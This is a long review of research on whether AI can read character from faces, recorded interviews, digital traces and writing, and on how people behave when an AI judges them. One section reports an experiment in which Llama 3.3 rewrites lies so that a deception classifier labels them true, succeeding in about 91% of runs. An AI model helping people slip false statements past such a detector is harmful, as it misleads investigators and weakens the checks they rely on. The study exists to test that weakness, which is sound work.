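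A correlation does not reveal this kind of bias. If a model rates everyone one point too high, their order and the correlation stay the same. But the error matters when someone compares a score with a fixed threshold. An employer using this model who accepts only applicants with a conscientiousness score of at least 3.5 would accept people whose scores should have been as low as 2.5. If the model instead rated everyone too low, the same rule would reject people who should have passed.

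## Can character be read from a face, a voice or a recorded interview?

Some employers use software to score recorded interviews, and researchers have tried to infer personality from a single photograph. Evidence about such systems may show that they can predict any of three things: how people will judge a face, such as whether they will find it trustworthy; how the person will score on a personality questionnaire; or what the person will do, such as how long they will stay in a job. Success at the first doesn't imply success at the other two, because people can agree closely in how they judge a face and still misjudge the person's character.

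### Language models share people's impressions of faces

*Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases* (Lehr, Lothe and Banaji, 2026) reports 13 experiments, with almost 8,000 judgments, on whether language models judge character from faces as people do. In most of the experiments, a model saw two computer-generated faces and had to choose, for example, the more competent person. Earlier researchers had collected people's ratings of many faces, identified the shapes and textures that went with higher ratings, and altered faces to strengthen or weaken those features. The two faces in a pair differed by 2, 4 or 6 standard deviations on those features.

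When shown two faces, GPT-4o chose the one that people typically rate as more competent 87.8% of the time, and the one they typically rate as more trustworthy 72.7% of the time. For trustworthiness, it agreed with people in 97% of the most different pairs but only 53% of the most similar ones. In 66% of pairs of rhesus macaque photographs, it judged the monkey that people had rated nicer to be more trustworthy, so it had probably not just memorised ratings of particular faces.

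The researchers then asked GPT-4o which of two people was more likely to be a serial killer, be arrested for human trafficking or run a Ponzi scheme. It picked the person with the less trustworthy-looking face 68.7% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers had chosen crimes that GPT-4o would answer questions about, so this figure doesn't show how often it would refuse.

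Three newer models only judged competence and made three decisions: whom to hire as a university president, whose start-up to fund and who should manage a retirement portfolio. The table shows how often each model chose the more competent-looking face.

| Model | Who is more competent? | Decisions, all pairs | Decisions, most similar pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 75.2% | 48.3% |
| GPT-5 | 94.3% | 97.0% | 91.1% |
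| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 95.7% | 87.0% | 76.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 89.0% | 89.4% | 69.5% |

Lehr and colleagues estimate from earlier ratings that people would choose the expected face in about 63% of the competence comparisons. The models therefore look more biased than people, but part of the gap may arise because a single model answers consistently while people disagree with one another. A model that had learned the average impression perfectly would follow it more often than a typical person does. This can't fully explain GPT-4o's results, because people often rated the most extreme faces as less competent than moderate ones, while GPT-4o rated the extreme faces highest.

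The experiments also differ from real hiring because the models were given only faces and told to trust their instincts when unsure. The faces don't belong to real people, so the results can't show whether the judgments are accurate. Lehr and colleagues call the judgments errors because earlier research found that people's judgments of character from faces have little or no basis in reality.

The wording of a question can leave unclear whether it is about a person's character or the impression they make. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026) tells models to approximate how people in society might judge someone by appearance, which is a question about impressions. An employer who asks a model only whom to hire may get the same kind of answer and mistake it for information about the applicants themselves.

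### Can a photograph predict a questionnaire score?

The largest study of faces and careers uses a neural network that Kachur and colleagues built in 2020. They trained it on photographs from volunteers who had also filled in a Big Five questionnaire. Its scores correlated with the questionnaire scores at between 0.14 and 0.36, mostly above 0.2. At those correlations, the network would place 54% to 62% of people on the correct side of the median. This is better than guessing, but it is weak evidence for the second claim.

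*AI Personality Extraction from Faces* (Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues, 2025) applied a later version of the network, based on data from 128,453 people, to the LinkedIn photographs of 96,909 MBA graduates of leading US business schools. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Can Your Face Predict Your Salary?*, the graduates had not taken personality tests, so the researchers couldn't check their scores against questionnaires.

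They also had school directory photographs of 273 graduates, taken eight years earlier on average, so they could check whether the scores were consistent. People who scored a point higher than others in the directory photograph scored 0.57 to 0.69 points higher in their LinkedIn photograph, depending on the trait. The network evidently responds to something stable, but that could be facial features rather than character.

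The scores distinguish less well between traits. Among men, extraversion scores correlated 0.74 with openness scores and 0.70 with conscientiousness scores, although the Big Five are supposed to be distinct. *AI Personality Extraction from Faces* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, called the study impressive but acknowledged that, because the method uses machine learning, there is no simple way to say what the five traits are.

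### What did the photographs predict?

Guenzel and colleagues found which combination of the five scores was associated with the best results for each career outcome, separately for men and women. They then compared the 20% of graduates with the most favourable combination to the 20% with the least favourable.

| Outcome | Gap among men | Gap among women |
|---|---|---|
| Rank of MBA programme | 2.6 places | 6.6 places |
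| First pay, adjusted only for graduation year | 8.4% | 11.8% |
| First pay, adjusted for other factors | 4.3% | 4.7% |
| Pay growth to the fifth year | 2.2% | 2.4% |
| Time at first employer | 20% | 37% |

The second row leaves out the other factors. In the remaining rows, they include race, age, attractiveness as estimated by software, and features of the photograph. All of those rows except the first also include the business school.

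Gaps between extreme groups can look large even when a score is a poor guide to any one person. If the combined scores and the logarithm of pay are both normally distributed, we calculate that the adjusted pay gaps correspond to correlations of about 0.03. At that level, the scores would correctly predict whether someone earns above or below the median 51% of the time. Even the larger gaps in the second row would raise this only to 52% for men and 53% for women.

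Guenzel and colleagues compare the adjusted gap with the gap between Black and white graduates, which was 3.5% for men and 7.3% for women. They also describe it as larger than the premium for attractiveness, but their gap is between the top and bottom fifths of photo scores, while the premium is for a difference of one standard deviation in attractiveness. In a normal distribution, the top and bottom fifths are on average about 2.8 standard deviations apart. Measured between those fifths, the premium for attractiveness is about 3.9% for men, close to the 4.3% for photo scores, and 2% for women.

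A small correlation can still help an employer if it adds information that other measures lack. Guenzel and colleagues point out that school rank also explains little of the variation in pay, yet employers use it. The photo scores correlated only weakly with grades and test results, averaging 0.06 for men and 0.09 for women. In a smaller sample from top schools, adjusting for grades and tests left the pay gap at 22% for men and moved it from 15.5% to 16.1% for women. The size of those gaps is less trustworthy than their stability, because the analysis covered only 883 men and 217 women, and picking the best combination of five scores in a small sample exaggerates how well it works.

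### Other explanations for the career results

Revelio Labs, which supplied the pay figures, does not see employment contracts, so it estimates pay from details such as job title, employer, location and experience. The study therefore shows that faces are related to the kinds of job people hold, but it does not show that they are related to what each person earns.

Many of the photographs may also be newer than the results they are meant to predict. Men were about 30 when they finished their MBAs, but software estimated that they looked 34 in their photographs. Success could therefore have affected the photographs, since successful graduates can afford better haircuts and professional photographers. Scores were fairly consistent between old and new photographs, which makes this less worrying, but they did change somewhat.

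Grooming and pose could matter too. Guenzel and colleagues adjusted for glasses, smiling, blurriness and signs of editing, but they do not list hairstyle, make-up, facial hair or head angle among their controls. Andrews, Smart and Birhane (2024), in *The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions*, discuss a well-known classifier that guessed sexual orientation from photographs. It depended on make-up, facial hair and glasses, and most of all on head tilt and camera angle. Family wealth could also matter, because it can affect both how people look and which jobs they hear about. Comparing people from the same business school removes only part of that advantage.

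Employer bias is the hardest explanation to rule out. If employers prefer people who look conscientious, a score for looking conscientious will predict success even if the score has nothing to do with being conscientious. Adjusting for attractiveness doesn't solve this, since a face can look competent without being attractive.

*Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (2026) provides direct evidence that appearance changes how people rate job candidates. AI-generated faces scored 5.75 for attractiveness on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.99 for photographs of real people. Evaluators rated candidates with AI-generated faces slightly more hireable and trustworthy, by 0.16 and 0.13 points, although the effects of these faces were mixed overall. Seeing AI-generated faces also made evaluators rate the same real candidates lower, which can't be due to a change in the candidates'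 character.

Bias and real differences can both contribute to a link between appearance and career outcomes. *Do Looks Matter for an Academic Career in Economics* followed economists' jobs and research output over time. Appearance partly predicted their research productivity, but productivity explained only some of the link between appearance and jobs. The study attributes the rest to a demand for attractiveness in itself.

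The results on job tenure give somewhat better support for the third claim, because employees often decide when to leave. Graduates with higher photo scores for agreeableness and conscientiousness stayed longer, as earlier questionnaire studies would suggest. But bias could contribute here too, if managers give better treatment to people whose faces they like and those people stay as a result. Higher openness scores went with longer tenure for men and shorter tenure for women, which is hard to explain if the score measures the same trait in both.

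In the 2026 version of *AI Personality Extraction from Faces*, Guenzel and colleagues add that people earned more when the traits inferred from their photos matched the demands of their occupation. Employers could also produce that pattern by using stereotypes to match faces to jobs.

### How software scores a recorded interview

In an automated video interview, applicants answer set questions on camera, usually with no interviewer present. Software measures their words, voice, facial expressions and head movements, using much the same methods as the trained lie detectors. It summarises the measurements for each answer, and a model trained on earlier interviews converts these summaries into scores.

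HireVue, a large supplier of such assessments, sorts the qualities it measures into four groups: working with people, personality and work style, working with information, and technical skills. Guenzel and colleagues quote an early claim by the company that its video assessments gave "excellent insight" into qualities including personality traits.

Whether such claims hold depends heavily on the labels used in training. In *Automated Video Interview Personality Assessments*, Hickman, Bosch and colleagues (2022) used the words, voice and visible behaviour of 1,073 people across three sets of mock interviews. They trained some models to predict interviewers' ratings of each person's Big Five traits, and others to predict people's ratings of themselves. They then tested the models on the sets not used to train them.

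Hickman and colleagues found that the models trained on interviewers' ratings did better than those trained on self-ratings. Scores from the interviewer-trained models agreed with other measures of the same trait, were distinct from measures of different traits and predicted academic outcomes, although the evidence for their reliability was mixed. There was little evidence that the models trained on self-ratings were reliable or valid.

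*Beyond traditional interviews* reports a similar difference for the two traits below. Its models also used words, voice and expression together, so the figures don't show what the voice contributes alone. The second column gives correlations calculated from the share of variation that the models explained.

| What the model predicted | Variation explained | Correlation | Correct side of the median |
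|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated extraversion and conscientiousness | 12% | 0.35 | 61% |
| Observers' ratings of the same traits | 32% | 0.57 | 69% |
| Ratings of interview performance | 44% | 0.66 | 73% |

Interviewers' ratings are probably easier to predict because interviewers judge the same behaviour that the software measures. A friendly manner can raise both an interviewer's rating and the model's score, even if the applicant is not usually friendly. So accuracy on these ratings mainly supports the first claim, that a model can predict people's judgments. The link Hickman and colleagues found with academic outcomes is more valuable because it suggests that some of those judgments carry information about what people do outside the interview.

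*Beyond traditional interviews* reports that models explained more of the variation in a trait when the interview question was relevant to it, as Chawota and colleagues found for written answers. But scores seven months apart were not consistent enough to meet the researchers' standard for selecting staff.

More recent work has gone beyond personality. In *Are automated video interviews smart enough?*, Hickman, Tay and Woo (2025) examined whether interviews can be used to score cognitive ability. These scores can be checked against a conventional test, which is a firmer standard than an interviewer's impression.

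### Glasses, bookshelves and the end of facial analysis at HireVue

In 2021 journalists at the German broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk tested software from Retorio, a Munich company that scored personality from short videos. An actress's scores changed when she put on glasses or a headscarf. Adding a bookshelf to the background of a video also changed the scores. These changes don't alter anyone's personality, so the scores at least partly reflected something else. A model trained on people's impressions could learn such effects from them, since people may also think someone in front of a bookshelf looks more diligent.

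HireVue stopped using facial analysis in new assessments in 2020 and announced the decision in January 2021. It said its language analysis had improved so much that visual analysis now added little. That fits the lie-detection tests in which transcripts were more useful than video. Dropping the video analysis also removes one way that glasses or lighting could affect a score, but it doesn't show that the remaining scores are valid.

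### Is this physiognomy?

Physiognomy is the practice of inferring character from the body, especially the face. Andrews and colleagues argue that machine learning has revived it, and their examples include the network by Kachur and colleagues that produced the MBA graduates' scores. They describe how earlier physiognomists, such as the nineteenth-century Italian Cesare Lombroso, claimed to recognise born criminals by their faces, and how such theories helped to justify slavery and forced sterilisation. That history is a good reason to be careful about how people use these systems, but it isn't evidence about whether a particular score is accurate.

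Their scientific objection is that a model's accuracy doesn't show what it has learned. In one study they criticise, a model distinguished ID photographs of convicted criminals from those of other Chinese men with 89.5% accuracy. The study used fewer than 2,000 photographs. In the few it published, the convicted men wore black T-shirts and looked glum, while the others wore white collars and smiled.

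Stricter controls may not be enough. A 2024 study of political views tried to standardise grooming, posture and expression, but its model's predictions still had a correlation of 0.22 with participants' views. The paper suggested that liberals have smaller lower faces. Andrews and colleagues point out that the model used the features that change most when people tilt their heads forward, and they recommend holding participants' jaws in place with a bite bar.

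One reply is that a small correlation can be real even if nobody can explain it. Andrews and colleagues accept much of this. They don't dispute that the models find robust patterns that extend to new photographs, but they deny that this supports the researchers' interpretations. Guenzel and colleagues suggest that genes, hormones and the way others treat a person could all link face and personality, but they leave it to other researchers to identify the mechanism.

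The reply succeeds as a defence of prediction, because predicting questionnaire scores doesn't require a shared biological cause for faces and behaviour. A correlation of 0.2 in people outside the model's training data is evidence of some association, whatever produces it. Andrews and colleagues say that only biological evidence of a mechanism could establish a shared cause, and they are right that classification accuracy can't do so.

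An unexplained correlation is still a poor basis for hiring, because its cause determines when it will fail. If a score depends on head tilt, applicants can change it by lifting their chins. If it depends on employers' preferences for certain faces, a company that uses it to hire will repeat those preferences. The later success of the people the score favours will then seem to confirm it. To test the third claim properly, researchers would need a measure of performance that appearance can't influence, such as the quality of anonymous written work.

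Guenzel and colleagues say their study is not an argument for using photo scores in hiring. They note that an employer could adjust the scores to give equal results across racial groups and still reject individuals within each group because of their faces. Someone who had worked to become more conscientious might get the same score, because the change would not show in a photograph.

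## Can AI predict honesty and other conduct from past behaviour?

Past conduct seems a better basis for judging character than a face, partly because a record of conduct changes as the person changes. Records of phone calls, app use and Facebook activity contain some information about personality. Honesty is harder to predict, and very few researchers have compared an AI system's scores with dishonest acts they observed first-hand.

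### Why is moral character harder to score than the Big Five?

The Big Five personality traits include little that directly concerns morals, so an organised, outgoing person may still embezzle money. The HEXACO model adds honesty-humility, which Scientific American's *How to Pick a Great Worker* describes as the desire to do good and avoid wrongdoing.

Questionnaires measure honesty less well than the other traits. Dishonest people may well claim to be honest, whereas shy people have little reason to hide their shyness from a researcher. Asking more questions reduces random error but doesn't correct these false answers. A model trained on the answers may therefore give convincing liars high scores for honesty.

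Records of misconduct have a different problem, because they include only the people who got caught. Suppose a company has two departments of 500 people, with 50 thieves in each. Auditors watch one department closely and catch 20 of its thieves, but they catch only five in the other. A model trained on these records would treat working in the first department as a sign of dishonesty. The records would also label the 75 undetected thieves as honest.

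In an experiment, researchers can give everyone the same chance to cheat, but they often can't tell who took it. In one common design, people toss a coin in private and win money if they report heads. An honest group of 100 would report about 50 heads, so if 75 people report heads, about 25 of them probably lied, but researchers can't tell which ones. If a model learns to label everyone who reported heads as dishonest, about two thirds of those labels will be wrong.

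### Does one dishonest act reveal a dishonest person?

In the 1920s, the psychologists Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of American schoolchildren chances to cheat in different settings. Children who cheated in one setting often behaved honestly in another. In 1968, Walter Mischel made a similar argument about personality in general. According to this view, known as situationism, behaviour depends so much on the situation that a single act is weak evidence of a person's lasting traits.

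More recent work also finds that circumstances matter. *Students are more likely to cheat under intense pressure*, from the University of the Philippines, describes a study of 803 students. They were more likely to cheat when they felt pressured or thought cheating was justified, and less likely when they saw the act as cheating and morally wrong.

*It's the Situation and Your Disposition*, an experiment that gave 114 people an opportunity to cheat for gain, argues that situation and personality may also interact. Temptation might, for example, affect only people who are already inclined to cheat. If those people had always worked under close supervision, their records could be as clean as everyone else's.

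The main reply to situationism, which the psychologist Seymour Epstein developed in the late 1970s, is that a single act is like a single question in an exam. Each one is a poor measure of ability, but the average of many is much better. If behaviour on any two occasions has a correlation of *r*, the average over *k* occasions will correlate with the average over another *k* occasions at

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

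Its correlation with behaviour on one new occasion grows by the same factor as when we average several models' scores, with *r* in place of ρ. The table shows the results for an *r* of 0.2.

| Occasions averaged | Correlation with another average | Correlation with one new occasion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.38 |
| 50 | 0.93 | 0.43 |

A long record can therefore predict how honest someone will be on average, even though each act is a weak guide. It is much worse at predicting what the person will do next time. If *r* is 0.2, even an endless record would correlate at only 0.45 with behaviour on a single new occasion. The calculation also assumes that future temptations resemble past ones, so years of honest expense claims may be little help in predicting how someone would respond to a large bribe.

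### What do digital traces reveal?

Phones and social media accounts record thousands of small acts, which makes them a convenient source of such averages. In *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013) analysed the Facebook Likes of 58,466 American volunteers. They made a table with a row for each person and a column for each of 55,814 things the volunteers had liked, such as bands, films and brands. They compressed each row into 100 numbers that summarised the main patterns, and used regression to predict people's questionnaire scores from those numbers.

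The predictions correlated 0.43 with openness scores from a questionnaire. Kosinski and colleagues say the Likes are roughly as informative about openness as the questionnaire, because people who took the questionnaire twice got scores that correlated only 0.50. This is a low standard for the Likes to match, because errors on both occasions reduce that correlation. If those errors were unrelated, the questionnaire would correlate about 0.71 with people's stable level of openness, and the predictions from Likes about 0.61.

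Likes also predicted whether people drank, smoked or took drugs, with AUCs between about 0.65 and 0.73. But people reported these habits themselves in online surveys, so a drug user who denied using drugs counted as a non-user.

In *Predicting personality from patterns of behavior collected with smartphones* (2020), Stachl, Au and colleagues ran an app for 30 days on the Android phones of 624 volunteers. The app logged more than 25 million events, including calls, app use, locations and battery charging, but did not record what people said or wrote. The volunteers also answered a 300-item personality questionnaire.

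Calls at night and the number of outgoing calls were among the best predictors of extraversion. The model predicted conscientiousness from signs such as regular hours and checking the weather. The table compares these results with those of a meta-analysis of social media traces cited in *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits*.

| Trait | Facebook Likes | Smartphone records | Meta-analysis of social media |
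|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.30 or less | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Extraversion | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| Agreeableness | 0.30 or less | 0.05 | 0.29 |
| Neuroticism | 0.30 or less | Not above baseline | 0.33 |

Stachl and colleagues' smartphone model could not predict any of the traits closest to honesty, namely agreeableness and its narrower components, which include genuineness and modesty. It did better with sense of duty, a component of conscientiousness, at 0.29. The model may have failed on agreeableness because the app recorded how often people called each other but not whether they were kind or sincere on those calls.

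Results had not improved much by 2020, when another meta-analysis found an average correlation of about 0.3. Models were more accurate when they also used demographic information. This may help researchers, but it means that two people with identical records can get different scores because of characteristics such as age or sex.

Some researchers use similar records to study outcomes other than personality. *Digital Phenotyping of Lifestyle Profiles and Mental Well-Being in German Adults* uses two weeks of data from the same phone app to group people by lifestyle and compare their well-being. *Predicting financial trouble using call data* uses phone logs to predict financial trouble. Financial trouble is closer to the conduct that matters to a lender, but honest people can also get into it through illness or unemployment.

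### Can a model judge people from a group exercise?

Some employers use assessment centres, where candidates work on simulated business tasks while trained observers rate them. *From Tasks to Traits* (August 2026) tested whether a language model could infer traits from this kind of behaviour. The researchers recorded 363 people in short online group discussions. Separate programs transcribed the speech and identified who was speaking, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, since superseded, scored each person on the Big Five personality traits, narcissism and intelligence.

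Gemini's scores were fairly consistent but had only weak correlations with people's results on tests of the same traits:

| Trait | Correlation with test | Correct side of the median |
|---|---|---|
| Openness, intelligence | 0.20 | 56% |
| Narcissism, extraversion, agreeableness | 0.12 to 0.16 | 54% to 55% |
| Emotional stability, conscientiousness | 0.07 to 0.11 | 52% to 54% |

The result for conscientiousness was not reliably better than chance. Agreement between repeated runs was 0.75 to 0.92, depending on the trait, but those figures are for the average of four runs. We calculate that the reliability of a single run was 0.43 to 0.74, so an employer who ran the model only once would get noticeably less stable scores.

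The researchers also had eight trained people rate 100 of the transcripts and averaged four people's ratings for each. Gemini's correlations with the trait tests were higher than the human raters' for most traits. The advantage is uncertain, because with 100 transcripts a correlation of 0.15 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.05 to 0.34. The human raters worked only from transcripts, so the result doesn't show that Gemini would do better than observers who can see and hear the candidates.

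Gemini did not separate the traits well, so a high score for narcissism might partly reflect something else, such as extraversion. The scores also had adverse impact by gender, meaning that an employer who used them to select people would favour one gender over the other. They also depended on the amount and clarity of the speech.

*From Tasks to Traits* concludes that the scores are not good enough to be the only basis for selecting people, but could be a cheap addition to other assessments. It also suggests that richer input would probably raise the correlations, which is plausible because the discussions were brief.

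The evidence on narcissism from other sources is mixed. Härtel twice asked Microsoft's Copilot to judge seven traits from 406 LinkedIn profiles. The two sets of scores correlated at up to 0.81 for easily observed traits, but as low as 0.31 for less visible ones. Copilot did better than chance on intelligence, openness and extraversion, with correlations of 0.20 to 0.24, but not on the less visible traits. It also rated people too favourably. By contrast, PsyPost's *AI is surprisingly good at predicting narcissism based on LinkedIn profiles* describes a study in which machine-learning models detected narcissism. Copilot had no labelled profiles to learn from, which may explain some of the difference.

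### Do scores from leadership simulations predict careers?

A more successful system scores what people write in simulations of a leader's job. The psychologists Pieter Bronkhorst and Jurgen Becker built it from the answers of 15,411 applicants for leadership roles, who each wrote about 2,200 words in response to about 20 business problems (Dolan, 2026, *Can an algorithm judge a future leader?*).

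An algorithm first grouped words and ideas that often occurred together into 38 themes. Psychologists interpreted these as competencies, such as "strategic thinking" and "understanding emotions". Experts then labelled examples of each competency to train a model to find them in new answers. The model found 91% of the relevant passages, and 92% of the passages it picked out were relevant.

*Use of artificial intelligence in leadership competency development and selection* (2026) reports correlations of 0.63 to 0.73 between the model's scores and human scores across its samples. In the first test, the model and three experienced assessors scored 1,168 new applicants, and their scores correlated 0.63. The model also used more of the rating scale than people did. Bronkhorst and Becker count this as an advantage, but random scores can be widely spread too.

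The scores correlated 0.51 to 0.54 with real-world criteria, which Dolan describes as career outcomes. That would put about two thirds of people on the correct side of the median, far better than the photo scores of MBA graduates. But one sample contained only 80 leaders from a single manufacturing company, and at that size a correlation of 0.5 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.32 to 0.65. Bronkhorst works for Evalex Talent Solutions, an assessment firm, so a replication by researchers with no commercial interest would be valuable.

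The 80 leaders took part in a talent audit, an assessment of people who already worked at the company. If the career outcome was the level they had already reached, the scores may partly reflect what they learned while getting there. A stricter test would score people at the start of their careers and compare the scores with their later career outcomes.

Even a perfect forecast of who gets promoted would not measure honesty, because someone who writes an excellent plan for rescuing a factory may also be willing to falsify its accounts.

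### Has anyone tested AI on actual dishonesty?

There are few direct tests, and most of the related research measures something else. Dai, Jayaratne and Jayatilleke (*Explainable Personality Prediction Using Answers to Open-Ended Interview Questions*, 2022) trained a model on the written answers of more than 58,000 job applicants, who also rated themselves on the HEXACO personality traits. Among applicants held out of training, the model's honesty-humility scores correlated 0.37 with self-ratings.

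This is a respectable result for predicting a questionnaire score, but Dai and colleagues did not measure what the applicants did. Job applicants want to look honest both in the interview and on the questionnaire, so some of the correlation could reflect how hard they tried to impress. The researchers also worked for the company that ran the interviews.

Dai and colleagues cite research that links honesty-humility to misconduct at work. Suppose the questionnaire correlates −0.4 with misconduct, and the model's scores relate to misconduct only through the questionnaire. The scores would then correlate about −0.15 with misconduct (0.37 × −0.4). That would put 55% of people on the correct side of the median for misconduct.

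*Predicting honest behavior based on Eysenck personality traits and gender* (2025) comes closer to a direct test. Researchers gave 102 trainee pilots and air traffic controllers a coin-toss task, then used machine learning to predict who would behave honestly. However, the model used gender and three personality traits rather than past conduct. The study of Philippine students also used machine learning, predicting cheating from students' attitudes and motives.

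To test whether past behaviour predicts dishonesty, researchers would need to know what each person actually did. They could use a computer task that records participants' true scores while they report their own, or a game show in which contestants openly keep or break a promise. Researchers have already used the game show setting to test AI advice to human judges. They would also need to observe each person on several occasions with different temptations. *How often do you cheat?*, by Leisge, Kaczmarek and Schaefer, examined whether cheating was stable across a spot-the-difference task, a throwing task and a test of strength, but its 63 participants were too few to measure that stability precisely.

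The system would have to score everyone's earlier behaviour before the test began, and predict their conduct in the test better than a simple prediction from age, sex and a questionnaire. If the true correlation between the scores and that conduct were 0.15, researchers would need about 350 people for an 80% chance of detecting it.

The earlier behaviour might not need to involve honesty. Li (2026), in *The Effect of Prompt Construct Relevance on the Validity*, scored the personality of 133 people from chatbot conversations about their career interests. The scores were about as valid as those from questions designed to measure personality. Nobody knows yet whether this is also true of honesty, which may show only when someone has something to gain by lying.

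A test in a real workplace would also need to scrutinise everyone equally, for example by auditing staff at random. If managers watch people with low honesty scores more closely, they will catch more of them misbehaving, and the scores will look accurate even if they don't predict misconduct.

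## What changes when people know that an AI is judging or advising?

Most of the systems described so far learned from people who were not trying to influence a machine's verdict. People who know that software will judge them can change what they write or how they present themselves, so patterns from the training data may no longer hold. The results also depend on whether the people who receive the software's verdicts choose to act on them.

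### Can a chatbot help liars get past a detector?

Pfründer and colleagues tested whether rewording could fool their classifier, which had correctly judged 78% of new statements. They asked people recruited online and the language model Llama 3.3 to rewrite short personal stories so that the classifier would label a lie as true or a true story as a lie. The rewrites had to keep the meaning and approximate length. Writers had up to ten attempts and received the classifier's verdict and confidence after each one. The results cover 223 people and 278 runs of the language model.

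| Task | People's success rate | Language model's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Make a lie pass as true | 52.7% | 90.6% |
| Make a true story look like a lie | 52.2% | 4.2% |

The classifier originally judged all of these stories correctly with at least 80% confidence, so its less confident judgments would probably be even easier to overturn.

The language model made similar changes regardless of the task, and those changes tended to make a story look honest. People changed several cues in opposite directions depending on the task, mostly as theories of deception predict. This fits Hartwig and Bond's finding that people use roughly the right cues even though they name the wrong ones. But the experiment used only one classifier, so people's changes may partly reflect its particular weaknesses.

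Rewording can change a verdict even when nobody is trying to fool the classifier. When the researchers asked the model for a single ordinary paraphrase, 35.4% of the lies passed as true. When the model tried to fool the classifier, 53.8% passed on its first attempt. Some verdicts were likely to change anyway, because the researchers had picked stories with unusually confident scores. But they had picked the true stories the same way, and the classifier labelled only 0.8% of those as lies after an ordinary paraphrase.

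A liar with a chatbot therefore doesn't need to know anything about cues to deception. Suppose half of a set of statements are lies and the classifier would judge every statement correctly in its original wording. If every liar then used the language model as successfully as in the experiment, and honest people changed nothing, a "true" verdict would be right only about 52% of the time. A "lie" verdict would still be reliable, but the classifier would catch fewer than one liar in ten. Real liars usually can't see a detector's score and try again, so the first-attempt figure may be a better guide to what happens in practice.

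Investigators could also change a classifier's result by accident. Pfründer and colleagues warn that retelling, translating or summarising a lie might make it look true, so a classifier tested on people's own words may not work on an interpreter's version or a police officer's notes.

One possible defence is to look for signs of rewriting. Simple classifiers could tell the original stories from the rewritten ones about 80% of the time. But honest people also use chatbots to tidy up their writing, so signs of rewriting don't show that someone is lying. Developers could instead train detectors on reworded lies, though this experiment did not test that.

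### How do applicants and workers respond to an AI assessor?

People also change how they present themselves when they have nothing to hide. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports 12 studies with 13,342 participants. People described themselves as more analytical and less intuitive when they thought an AI would assess them.

In one experiment, 513 people imagined applying to a college and rated how analytically and how intuitively they would approach a task. Those who expected an AI assessor described themselves as more analytical than those who expected a human (an average of 6.00 out of 7, compared with 5.59) and less intuitive (4.20, compared with 4.82). In another experiment, the average analytical score was 5.42 among people who were not being assessed, 5.60 among those who expected a human assessor and 5.85 among those who expected an AI.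 If the unassessed answers are the most candid, an AI assessor distorts self-descriptions more than a human one does.

The effect also appeared when people had something to gain. In one study, 1,789 people ranked eight attributes by how well each described them, knowing that the result would decide whether they could join a pool of research participants. Those who expected an algorithm to assess them ranked analytical attributes slightly higher. Freelancers applying for a real event-planning job also described themselves as more analytical when the advertisement mentioned an AI assessor, but the researchers could not fully randomise who saw which advertisement.

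The cause seems to be a belief that AI gives more weight to analysis than to emotion and intuition. The effect reversed when participants first wrote down a reason why an algorithm might be able to focus on emotions and intuition: they then described themselves as slightly less analytical than people who expected a human assessor. Applicants are thus adapting to their beliefs about AI, which may not be true of the system assessing them. Telling participants that an AI would handle the early stages and a human would make the final decision reduced the effect but did not remove it.

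The effect was stronger among younger people, so it can change how applicants rank as well as who passes a fixed threshold. Goergen and colleagues estimate that 27% of participants would reach an analytical score of 6 only if an AI assessed them. This figure probably overstates the assessor's influence, because some people would cross any threshold by chance when they answer the same questions twice.

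Most of these results concern how people describe themselves, but Almog, Lippman and Martin (*When an AI Judges Your Work*, 2026) found changes in the work itself. They paid 208 people to write captions for 20 photographs, and told some that ChatGPT would grade the captions and the rest that a graduate student would. The ChatGPT group wrote longer captions (251 characters on average, compared with 229) but spent less time on each one. For captions of the same length, the ChatGPT group's were about 0.12 to 0.21 standard deviations worse in quality, whether people or a language model graded them. Participants competed for bonuses only against others with the same kind of grader, so a belief that ChatGPT would be lenient can't easily explain the difference.

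The ChatGPT group was also more likely to use outside tools (roughly 20% compared with 10%), judging mainly by whether they pasted in text. These tools did not explain the lower quality, since captions written with them tended to be better.

Some job applicants described similar tactics in interviews and Reddit comments analysed in *Expecting Too Much, Getting Too Little* (2026), including using keywords, forcing smiles or eye contact for the camera, and having chatbots write their answers. These accounts show that the tactics exist but not how common they are. A system trained on mock interviews could mistake a forced smile for friendliness, and an answer written by a chatbot reveals little about the applicant's personality.

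### Does an algorithm make people readier to accuse?

In *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*, von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when judges can consult a lie detector. Writers produced one true and one false statement about their weekend plans, and could earn £2 if a judge believed the false one. The researchers trained a classifier on these statements. It classified 66.9% of them correctly, catching 81% of the lies but labelling 47% of the true statements as lies.

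Another 2,040 people each judged one statement. They knew that half of the statements were lies, that a correct judgement would earn them 50 pence, and that an accusation could cost the writer a bonus. One group judged without the classifier, one always saw its prediction, and one could buy the prediction for five pence. Each group of 510 people judged 255 lies and 255 true statements. The table shows the results, with counts calculated from the reported percentages. The last row shows what would happen if judges always followed the classifier.

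| Judges | Share of writers accused | Lies caught | Honest statements called lies | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No algorithm | 19% | 40 | 58 | 46% |
| Verdict always shown | 30% | 94 | 61 | 56% |
| Verdict for sale | 32% | 83 | 79 | 51% |
| Always follow the classifier | 64% | 206 | 120 | 67% |

Without the algorithm, judges accused few people and were no better than chance. When everyone saw its verdict, they caught more than twice as many lies and made about the same number of false accusations. When judges could buy the verdict, false accusations rose from 58 to 79, a difference that is only just statistically significant. By rejecting many of the algorithm's accusations, judges protected some honest writers but also let many liars go.

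Only 31% of the people who could buy the AI's verdict did so. They accused 58% of the writers they judged of lying, compared with 20% for those who didn't buy it. When the verdict was "lie", buyers accused the writer 85% of the time, compared with 40% for people who were shown the verdict without asking for it.

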